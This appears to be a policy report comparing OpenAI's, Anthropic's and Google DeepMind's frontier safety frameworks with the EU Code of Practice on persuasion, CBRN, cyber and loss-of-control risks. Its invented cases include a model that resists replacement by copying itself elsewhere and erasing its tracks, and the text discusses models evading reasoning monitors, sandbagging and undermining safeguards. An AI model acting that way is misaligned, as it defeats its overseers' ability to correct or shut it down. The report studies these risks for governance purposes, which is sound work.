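According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would now deal with persuasion in three other ways. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ruled out using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricted the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it would keep investigating misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

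In the framework, OpenAI added that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". As its own contribution, it cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops a technical standard for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state legislation on the subject in Florida and California. OpenAI reported in February that it had been attaching C2PA records to generated images and videos, but these records would not help much against a chatbot that persuades people in a text conversation.

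These measures have an advantage over a capability threshold because they address what people do with a model. A charity and a propaganda unit may need the same persuasive skill, and OpenAI can ban the propaganda unit without withholding the model from the charity. However, none of the measures requires OpenAI to assess how persuasive a model is before release, or sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would withhold it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release and would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring afterwards.

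Monitoring also depends on customers using the model through OpenAI. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, OpenAI could not monitor the service's conversations or close its account. The 2023 framework dealt with this by requiring tighter security for any model that scored high on persuasion. Under the 2025 framework, a model gets that protection only if it reaches a threshold in a category OpenAI still tracks, such as cybersecurity.

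### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criteria they failed.

Persuasion probably passes OpenAI's plausibility test, which requires only that a path to harm can be identified. For example, a government could use a model to hold private conversations with hundreds of thousands of people in a tense border region, feeding each of them rumours about a neighbouring ethnic group until violence broke out. It is harder to say how likely this is, because thousands of people would have to choose to act on what they had heard.

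Whether persuasion is measurable is disputed. OpenAI had tested for it since 2024, but the criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a shift in survey answers is only distantly related to mass violence. An AI safety researcher whom Goldman and Kahn quoted anonymously said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical or cyber attack. Biological weapons tests have a similar gap between answering questions about laboratory work and killing people, but the gap is wider for persuasion because the result depends so much on the audience, the competing messages it hears and how many people the model can reach.

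Severity is the criterion that persuasion most plausibly fails. In 2023, OpenAI worried about the high level mainly because of its effect on elections and democracy. Someone who used a model to steal an election would do enormous damage, but possibly without killing anyone or causing a measurable loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. Persuasion meets the definition only through later consequences, such as a war that the fraudulent winner starts. This was probably OpenAI's main reason for excluding persuasion, because it mentioned its definition of severe harm in the same sentence as the exclusion. The Code's drafters did not face this difficulty, because they linked manipulation to democratic processes and fundamental rights without requiring a number of deaths.

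By OpenAI's own reasoning, persuasion qualifies as net new even though propaganda is ancient, because the definition takes account of scale and cost. A government in 2021 could not have given every voter a patient, well-informed personal canvasser, and OpenAI argued in 2023 that models would make skilled persuasion almost free.

The last criterion, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is the most contested. Opinions usually change slowly, and journalists and opponents can answer a false claim, which supports OpenAI's decision. But a vote takes place on a fixed day. If a deceptive campaign wins a referendum by one point, the result may stand even if most of the deceived voters change their minds within a month.

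OpenAI applied the criteria more flexibly to AI self-improvement. It justified tracking that capability by calling rapid acceleration in AI research a "potentially irremediable risk" whose harmful consequences were hard to predict. Those consequences are also indirect, since faster research does not directly cause deaths. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that losing control of AI is worse and harder to reverse than a manipulated election. But the five criteria alone do not explain why OpenAI accepted an uncertain chain of events for self-improvement but not for persuasion.

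They also don't explain why OpenAI didn't make persuasion a Research Category. That group is for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm, including those that nobody can yet measure rigorously. If measurement had been the only problem, persuasion would have belonged there. Its absence suggests that OpenAI either did not believe persuasion could lead to severe harm or thought the company's other policies were sufficient.

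### The critics and OpenAI's case

The most detailed criticism came from Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the first version, because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, and that OpenAI could handle medium risks elsewhere. But he objected to dropping the top of the old scale, arguing that society could not cope with a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, even with preparation.

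Mowshowitz thought the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He conceded that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can correct after they begin. But he thought harms from persuasion might not be correctable, because the people who would have to correct them might have been persuaded not to, and a sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its developers that it was harmless.

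This is a serious argument about a model rated critical, but OpenAI had never rated a model above medium. Mowshowitz answered that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem, and his case is stronger on this point. OpenAI tracked AI self-improvement before any of its models had reached the critical level, and its thresholds are meant to give warning. By dropping persuasion, OpenAI gave up both the threshold and the regular tests that would have shown a model approaching it.

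Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence for that motive. Courtney Radsch, whose affiliations include the Brookings Institution, told them that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. Her examples are good reasons to regulate persuasion, but most of them would fall below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, and the company says it handles such risks through other policies.

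Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models seemed to be "inching up" on them. OpenAI's published scores only weakly support the idea that its models were becoming more persuasive. GPT-4o had barely reached medium in August 2024, and the later models were still at medium. On the ChangeMyView test, o1 was in the same range as GPT-4o. The timing also looked awkward because OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, one day after the company changed the rules.

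The anonymous researcher defended OpenAI, saying that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion. He also considered persuasion more ambivalent than the other risks. As an example of its benefits, Goldman and Kahn cited a study by researchers at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

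In the framework, OpenAI defended its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, while its other safety work covers lesser harms. This division is sensible if the other work measures the risk from persuasion. OpenAI promised to keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, but it set no schedule and did not say what result would lead it to reconsider.

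### What experiments showed a year later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), published in June 2026, is the largest test so far of AI against skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. The models came from several companies and included OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported the work.

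In the first three experiments, each participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI or a human persuader and did not tell them which they had. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They could prepare in advance, and the best could win bonuses of £1,000.

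Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. It beat the debaters by 6.0 points. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

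The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accuracy mattered less, since participants were mostly unable to tell true claims from false ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

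A fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, after talking either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These results support the critics on measurement. With thousands of volunteers and a lot of money, researchers can compare a model's persuasive ability with that of the best people they can recruit. OpenAI had surveyed a similar number of people for one part of its GPT-4o study, so cost would not have been a decisive obstacle. However, the experiments measure opinions and small donations, not how many deaths or how much economic damage a persuasive model could cause.

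They also strengthen the case that the risk is net new. The researchers paid their canvassers £140 an hour, so a million 14-minute conversations would cost about £33 million. A campaign would also have to find enough canvassers. With a model, the campaign could run all the conversations at once for much less.

In December 2024 OpenAI kept o1 at medium partly because the model did not outperform the best human writers. By 2026 several models were outperforming champion debaters in live written argument, which is far above the "typical" person in the definition of medium. On the old scale, OpenAI would have faced a difficult decision about whether to rate such models high. They might still not have counted as high, since the study did not measure whether a model could change a whole country. A high rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards before release.

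The strongest evidence for OpenAI's position came from a follow-up in September 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Most of the change from a single conversation therefore wears off by itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuaded people cannot be won back.

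A model that people talk to every day might have a more lasting effect, which the researchers leave as a question for future work. The decay also doesn't help if people vote on the evening of the conversation. The average effect was far below the critical level that worried Mowshowitz, since more than half of the initial opponents remained unconvinced.

The effects would probably be smaller outside the study. The participants were paid to take part and gave a stranger their attention for 15 minutes, which few voters would do for a political campaign. The conversations were all in writing, where a model's speed matters most. A friend or family doctor might also be much more persuasive than any of the human experts in the study.

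The researchers raise the possibility that, even if everyone has access to the same persuasive models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models will argue for. OpenAI's replacement policies largely leave this out. Investigations of misuse and bans on campaigning are directed at customers and do not limit OpenAI's own influence.

### The Code's drafts at the time

When OpenAI removed persuasion, the Code's drafters had published three drafts that named manipulation as a systemic risk, the latest five weeks earlier. Goldman and Kahn saw a parallel between OpenAI's change and that latest draft, which some members of the European Parliament complained had made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The complaint applied only to part of the subject, since manipulation itself was still on the draft's obligatory list.

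OpenAI did not mention the Code when it explained its decision. The Code was still a draft, so OpenAI had no obligation to follow it, and the text could still have changed. However, OpenAI's framework says the company considers "relevant legal and policy mandates", where appropriate, when it decides which risks to track. OpenAI signed the finished Code that summer, committing itself to assessing manipulation a few months after removing persuasion from its own framework. It covered manipulation again in May 2026, in a separate compliance document.

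## The four entries set against the frameworks in force in July 2025

When the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, the three companies' frameworks in force were version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The table shows how each company dealt with the Code's four specified systemic risks.

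| Entry in the Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Threshold | Threshold for biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study | Threshold |
| Cyber offence | Under study | Threshold | Threshold |
| Loss of control | Threshold for AI R&D automation only | Threshold for AI R&D automation; other parts under study | Threshold for AI R&D automation; provisional threshold for deceptive alignment |
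| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Absent | Absent |

"Threshold" means the company had defined a level of ability at which it would add safeguards. "Under study" means it had named the capability in its framework and promised to investigate it, but had not set such a level. "Absent" means its framework contained no commitment to test for the risk. A gap in the table is not a breach of the Act, because a company could still test for a risk its framework left out, and Article 55 did not apply until 2 August.

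Eight of the twelve cells contain a threshold, but several of those thresholds cover only part of the Code's entry.

### CBRN

All three companies had a threshold for models that help people with little training. Anthropic's was CBRN-3, the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. OpenAI's high threshold was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to "create known biological or chemical threats", where "counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could do without the model.

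Google DeepMind had a single level, CBRN uplift 1. A model reached this level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses) and if that help produced "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event".

These thresholds match the part of the Code's entry about lowering the barriers for malicious people. The Code also covers models that make an attack much more harmful, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had a higher threshold for that. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme that already had experts. A model reached OpenAI's critical threshold if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that American health authorities rank as most dangerous. A model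 also reached it if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Google DeepMind's single level did not cover such help to experts.

The Code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as do Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of these, OpenAI tracked only biological and chemical capabilities and made nuclear and radiological ones a Research Category. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs, as well as the problem of classified knowledge. It still built safeguards to stop its models from helping with nuclear and radiological weapons, and tested whether the models refused.

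That reasoning is stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so its maker needs neither fissile material nor a secret bomb design. OpenAI said its work on nuclear risk informed its work on radiological risk, which it called "related but distinct". It gave no separate reason for not setting a radiological threshold.

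Even where a threshold covered all four types, the companies focused mainly on biology. Anthropic defined CBRN-4 as the ability to raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. Google DeepMind's only example of a mass casualty event involved a self-replicating agent. OpenAI said it would prioritise biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. This emphasis is reasonable because a contagious pathogen can kill far more people than a chemical release, but a biological test reveals little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents. The Code requires tests that are appropriate for the risk, so a signatory would have to explain why biological tests were enough.

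The Code's entry covers accidents as well as attacks, while all three companies wrote about deliberate harm. Anthropic referred to deploying weapons, OpenAI to terrorism and Google DeepMind to attacks. The difference matters less for testing, because a model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen can do so whether the novice is malicious or careless.

The word "accidents" matters more for safeguards. One of OpenAI's options was "trust-based access", giving a dangerous capability only to people who are unlikely to misuse it. This would keep the capability from terrorists but would not prevent an accident at a respectable laboratory. A signatory that takes "accidents" seriously would need a scenario for such an accident and some way to reduce the risk, such as testing how often the model gives unsafe advice to qualified scientists.

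The companies also compared their models with different baselines. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind assumed an attacker without generative AI. The Code's entry refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" but gives no baseline.

A fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each year's model makes a novice 30 percent more likely to succeed than the previous year's model. A company that compares each model only with the last one might call every increase minor, even though after five years the novice would be about 3.7 times as likely to succeed as at the start. The Code leaves the choice of baseline to the signatory, which has to justify its risk tiers to the AI Office.

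### Cyber offence

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reached OpenAI's high level if it removed "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses that matter in real attacks.

A model could also reach the critical level in two ways. It could find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. Or it could invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

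Google DeepMind distinguished its cyber levels by the target of the attack. A model reached cyber autonomy level 1 if it drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with weak security, for example by automating them. It reached cyber uplift level 1 if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks, including those on critical national infrastructure, to a tenth or less of what it was with the AI tools of 2024.

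Google DeepMind's cyber uplift level 1 and both of OpenAI's levels fit the Code's entry on "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" well. Google DeepMind's cyber autonomy level 1 is broader than the entry in one respect, because it was meant to include attacks that are large in scale but hardly sophisticated. For example, criminals might use a model to lock the computers of 5,000 small medical practices, each by the same simple trick. A signatory could argue that the Code's entry does not cover such an attack.

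Anthropic had no cyber threshold, meaning it had not decided how capable a model would have to be in this area before it needed stronger safeguards. It listed "cyber operations" as the only capability under ongoing assessment, a category for abilities that could pose serious risks but for which it did not yet know where to set a threshold. Its description was close to the Code's and covered destructive and sophisticated attacks, new zero-day exploits, complex malware, and large intrusions that are hard to detect.

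Its reason was that stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities to fix weaknesses first. Google DeepMind had the same doubt, writing that cyber defence might improve as models became more capable, which made the net harm from a stolen model "relatively ambiguous". But it still set cyber thresholds, and used this doubt as a reason to recommend a modest level of security at them. Uncertainty about whether attackers or defenders gain more is a good argument for flexible safeguards, but a weaker one for not deciding in advance when to review them.

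Anthropic promised to consult experts, to consider giving access to advanced cyber abilities in stages, and to test models either before or after release. It hoped to publish updates about every six months. The Code is stricter. A signatory must complete a full assessment of cyber offence before it places a model on the market, and it must set measurable tiers for the risk. It can still take Anthropic's argument into account, since Appendix 1.3 lists the balance between offence and defence among the factors to consider. That balance can affect how serious a company judges the risk to be, but the company must still set tiers.

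### Loss of control

The Code has one entry for loss of control, while the companies divided the subject among several items with different names and different consequences.

| Part of the Code's entry | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating or improving AI models | Two thresholds: AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | Two thresholds for AI self-improvement: high and critical | Two thresholds for machine learning R&D, treated as misuse |
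| Self-replication | Checkpoint that leads to further testing | Under study, as autonomous replication and adaptation | No separate item; partly covered by deceptive alignment |
| Deception | Covered only once a model reaches an AI R&D threshold | Under study, as sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Two provisional thresholds for instrumental reasoning |
| Resisting shutdown | Covered only once a model reaches an AI R&D threshold | Under study, as part of autonomous replication | Covered by the same provisional thresholds |

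All three companies had firm thresholds for AI R&D automation, but they measured it differently. A model reached Anthropic's lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. A model reached OpenAI's high level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's lower level required a substantial acceleration of AI progress overall, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024.

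Anthropic expressed its upper threshold, AI R&D-5, in terms of effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. It estimated that raw computing power for the leading models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, that better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training added roughly another factor of 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 35 a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if it led to two years of such growth in a single year, which is 35 times 35, or very roughly a factor of 1,000.

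OpenAI's critical level was full automation of AI research. One possible sign was a research agent better than any human scientist. The other was an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. Google DeepMind's upper level was a model that could automate the whole process of AI research at a competitive cost.

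These differences could lead the companies to different decisions about the same model. A model that tripled the speed of AI progress would pass Anthropic's upper threshold and Google DeepMind's lower one, which both correspond to roughly a doubling. It would not show OpenAI's second sign of a critical model, a fivefold acceleration. For this category, OpenAI required only tighter security at the high level, but at the critical level it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The comparison is rough because each company would measure progress in its own way.

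A threshold for AI research also protects only indirectly against loss of control. OpenAI explicitly connected the two, warning that very fast progress could outpace its oversight, including its ability to maintain control of the model itself. Google DeepMind still treated the risk as misuse by people. Both companies measured how much a model speeds up research, but a model can evade its operators without being good at research.

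Self-replication shows how far the companies had moved from the subject. In their first frameworks, all three had thresholds for autonomy that included it, and all three removed them within six months:

- In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold with a checkpoint, because it no longer believed that the abilities it had first had in mind needed stronger safeguards.
- In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy domain. It concluded that misuse of this ability needed no heightened safeguards on deployment, and that its new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the remaining risk.
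- In April 2025 OpenAI made autonomous replication a Research Category, because its threat models were not yet mature enough.

Each reason is plausible, and Anthropic was judging the level of ability, not whether the danger exists. Its checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Once a model reached that point, Anthropic would begin testing for the full AI R&D thresholds and for other risks, and would aim to have stronger security nearly in place. The Code's entry still included self-replication.

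Google DeepMind came closest to the Code's idea of loss of control, with two levels for "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to plan towards a goal. A model reached the first level if it had enough situational awareness (the ability to work out the details of the setting in which it operates) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) that Google DeepMind could no longer "rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

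The wording "rule out" means that a capable model counts even if it has always behaved well and nobody has proved that it wants to escape. Google DeepMind's response at this level was automated monitoring, in which another system reads the model's written reasoning and looks for signs of a plan against its operators. A model reached the second level when such monitoring was no longer enough, and Google DeepMind had no safeguard for that yet. The company described the whole section as exploratory.

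OpenAI's Research Categories had some practical effect too. If a model deliberately underperformed in tests, OpenAI would find a way around this or assume a cautious upper limit for its true ability. If a model tended to undermine safeguards, OpenAI would require protections that worked despite this, but only if the model had also reached high or critical capability in a Tracked Category (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement).

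Anthropic's approach similarly depended on a model's ability to do AI research. Its policy required an "affirmative case" only once a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. An affirmative case is an argument that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explains how the company has reduced them.

The Code requires measurable tiers for loss of control but lets signatories choose which abilities the tiers describe. A signatory might therefore try to reuse its AI R&D thresholds. Those thresholds alone would probably not be enough, because tiers based only on research ability would not cover a model that resisted shutdown but could not do research.

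### Harmful manipulation

None of the three companies had a threshold for manipulation or listed it as a capability under study. Only Anthropic gave a lack of knowledge as its reason. In a footnote, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

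Anthropic had a list for capabilities that it did not yet understand well enough to set a threshold. It put cyber operations on that list and promised testing and a record of the main results. It left persuasion off the list and made neither promise, although one could argue that consulting experts makes persuasion a risk under study.

OpenAI, by contrast, had tested persuasion for more than a year and then decided that the risk did not meet the five criteria it had introduced in April. Anthropic's reason could disappear as research improved, but OpenAI's would remain unless it changed its criteria or saw a clearer path from persuasion to severe harm. Google DeepMind did not mention persuasion or manipulation, saying only that future versions of its framework might include additional risk domains.

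The Code of Practice draws the opposite conclusion from a lack of knowledge. It says signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. On that view, a poorly understood risk needs more investigation before release. This does not make Anthropic's caution unreasonable, since a threshold based on a bad test could delay harmless models or create false confidence in dangerous ones, but a signatory cannot use a poor understanding of manipulation as a reason to leave it out of its assessment.

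Deception appears in both the manipulation and the loss of control entries, so a company could cover some forms of it without having a category for manipulation. Google DeepMind's thresholds for instrumental reasoning would apply to a model that lies to the engineers supervising it, but they were not designed for a model that helps a customer lie to the public. OpenAI's category for undermining safeguards had the same limit.

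### What happened at a threshold

The companies also differed in how they decided that a model had reached a threshold, which the table does not show. Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI ran automated tests with scores fixed in advance. An internal group of senior staff then reviewed all the evidence and could conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests. Google DeepMind set "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give warning before a model reached them.

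The consequences of reaching a risk level also differed. At CBRN-3, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Standard, a set of measures against persistent attempts at misuse and theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers. OpenAI would not release a model at the high level until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Google DeepMind required a written safety argument and an internal review before a model at a critical level for misuse became generally available. It also recommended security levels from a scale by the research organisation RAND, with level 2 for CBRN and cyber and levels 3 and 4 for machine learning R&D.

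The Code's security requirements went further than Anthropic's in one respect. In its May 2025 revision, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who turns against the company, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The Code requires a signatory's security goal to take account of insider threats, including threats from models, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the company's work. This requirement also offers some protection against loss of control.

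All three companies reserved the option to relax their safeguards if a competitor did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. OpenAI set more conditions, including that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote more generally that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

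Measure 4.2 of the Code contains no such exception. A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks from its model acceptable, whatever other companies are doing. It could try to include competitors' behaviour in its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to justify that definition to the AI Office.

### Four invented cases

The cases below show how the frameworks would have applied to particular models in July 2025. In each, a company has tested a new model before release and found that it has the capability described.

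Someone with a physics degree might steal a radiation source from a hospital to build a radiological device that scatters its contents across a city centre. If tests show that a new model would make such a person far more likely to succeed than the online resources of 2023 would, the model has reached CBRN-3 under Anthropic's policy, and the company must apply the ASL-3 Standard.

Google DeepMind's CBRN domain includes radiological attacks, but it is less certain that help with a radiological device would meet the CBRN uplift 1 threshold, which required an increased ability to cause mass casualties. Such a device might make several streets unusable for years but kill very few people. OpenAI had not specified how much help with one would be too much, although its models should refuse to help and its framework suggested that it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the American government.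 The Code covers such devices directly, because its entry names radiological weapons and sets no minimum number of deaths.

A criminal group wants to cut off a region's electricity and demand a ransom. Its members are competent programmers but could not find an unknown flaw in the grid operator's control software on their own. The model can find the flaw and write the code to exploit it.

Under OpenAI's framework, such a model reaches at least the high level if it can do this reliably, because it automates finding and exploiting weaknesses that matter in real attacks. If the group only had to type in its goal and the model invented a new way to attack the well-defended operator, the model would reach the critical level, and OpenAI would stop further development.

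Under Google DeepMind's framework, the answer depends on how much the model reduces the cost of the attack. Suppose an attack like this would have cost the group €3 million with the AI tools of 2024. If the model cuts that to €600,000, a fivefold reduction, it stays below cyber uplift level 1. If it cuts the cost to €300,000, a tenfold reduction, it reaches the level. Cyber autonomy level 1 does not cover this attack, assuming the operator has strong security.

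The case also fits Anthropic's description of cyber operations, but no test result would have automatically triggered safeguards. Anthropic could have chosen to delay the release or restrict access, and its policy allowed it to test the model after release. The Code's entry names critical infrastructure, so a signatory would have to compare the result with a tier it had already set.

**A model that resists shutdown.** In a hypothetical case, a logistics company uses a model to manage its servers. When staff begin to replace it with a newer one, the model copies itself to a rented machine and deletes the records of where it went. It is a skilled system administrator but a poor AI researcher. The Code's entry on loss of control describes this situation almost exactly, since people can no longer reliably shut the model down.

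The model reaches none of the thresholds for AI research. It might reach the checkpoint for software tasks in Anthropic's policy, which would lead to more tests and better security but would not require Anthropic to prevent the behaviour. Under OpenAI's framework, the case resembles autonomous replication, a category that expressly includes resisting shutdown. However, the behaviour had to amount to severe harm, and OpenAI's listed response was to make autonomous replication a Tracked Category, so it would have written the thresholds only after finding the problem. OpenAI would have had to act sooner if the model's skill at breaking out of systems also put it at the High level in cybersecurity, which required safeguards against misaligned models used widely inside the company.

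Only Google DeepMind had a threshold that applied directly. A model able to do this would have reached at least the first level for instrumental reasoning, and Google DeepMind would have monitored its written reasoning. If the model could hide its plan from the monitor, it would have reached the second level, for which no safeguard was ready. Google DeepMind said it might put a release or further development on hold if available safeguards were insufficient, but did not promise to.

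**A campaign aimed at voters.** Before a national election, a foreign intelligence service uses the model to run half a million friendly online accounts. Each one talks to a supporter of the governing party for weeks about football or grandchildren before starting to suggest that voting is pointless. The tests show that many people would not vote as a result and few would suspect anything.

The Code's entry on harmful manipulation covers every part of this: the large number of people, the long conversations, the influence that people cannot detect and the threat to an election. A signatory would have to compare the test results with its tiers for manipulation, and could not release the model until it found the risk acceptable.

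The model could not reach any threshold in the three companies' frameworks, however persuasive it was. The campaign involves no weapon, and the service needs no hacking skills to open ordinary accounts, so the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks do not apply. The thresholds for loss of control do not apply either, because the model does what its user wants.

The companies would have had to rely on their other rules. OpenAI's ban on using its products to manipulate political views clearly covers the campaign. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited spreading misinformation, which fits less well because "voting is pointless" is an opinion, not a false statement of fact. It also prohibited fraudulent and abusive practices, which might cover the fake accounts. But a company can enforce these rules only if it notices the campaign, and each conversation would look like small talk for most of its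 length.

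## Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, September 2025 to 2026

On 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the Commission published the Code, Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It added the company's first Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a comparable threshold then. The hypothetical campaign to keep voters at home, which no company's thresholds covered in July, could now have reached Google DeepMind's new threshold.

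### The manipulation level in version 3.0

A model reaches the level if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a world without generative AI.

Google DeepMind called its harmful manipulation level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk was "nascent", and it warned that it might change the level substantially. It still required manipulation to go through the same process as CBRN and cyber misuse. Google DeepMind also called its misalignment levels exploratory, but it offered those only as illustrations and set no conditions for accepting the risk.

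Under that process, the company develops safeguards for a model that reaches the level, such as training it to refuse, monitoring customers' use and verifying their identities. It then writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to approve the safety case before outsiders can use the model, but development can continue in the meantime. OpenAI's 2023 framework was stricter on this point, since a critical score for persuasion would have halted development.

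Google DeepMind may also take competitors' models into account in its safety case. If another public model has reached the same level with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can argue that its own release adds little risk. If several companies' models became highly manipulative at about the same time, each company could make this argument by citing the others' models.

Google DeepMind recommended security level 2 on RAND's scale for the model's weights, the same as for CBRN and cyber. It argued that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so more expensive security was not worth the burden on innovation. The same argument could have supported OpenAI's decision in April to stop tracking persuasion, but Google DeepMind used it only to decide how much security to recommend.

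Google DeepMind gave few reasons for adding the level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the addition put into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. That research dates from 2024, before the February 2025 version of the framework, which left manipulation out, so it cannot explain the timing on its own. Better tests may be part of the explanation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said that Google DeepMind had developed a new set of evaluations, some with human participants. The announcement does not mention the Code, although the framework uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" in its section on future updates.

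### The level beside the Code's entry

| | The Code's entry | Google DeepMind's level |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | People in "identified high stakes contexts" |
| Scale | Many people, or a few powerful ones | Severe harm, with no minimum number of people |
| Means | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially in long conversations | Manipulation through interactions with the model |
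| Effect | Distorted behaviour or beliefs | Changed beliefs and behaviour |
| Severity | No minimum; refers to democratic processes and fundamental rights | Additional expected harm at severe scale, with no figure |

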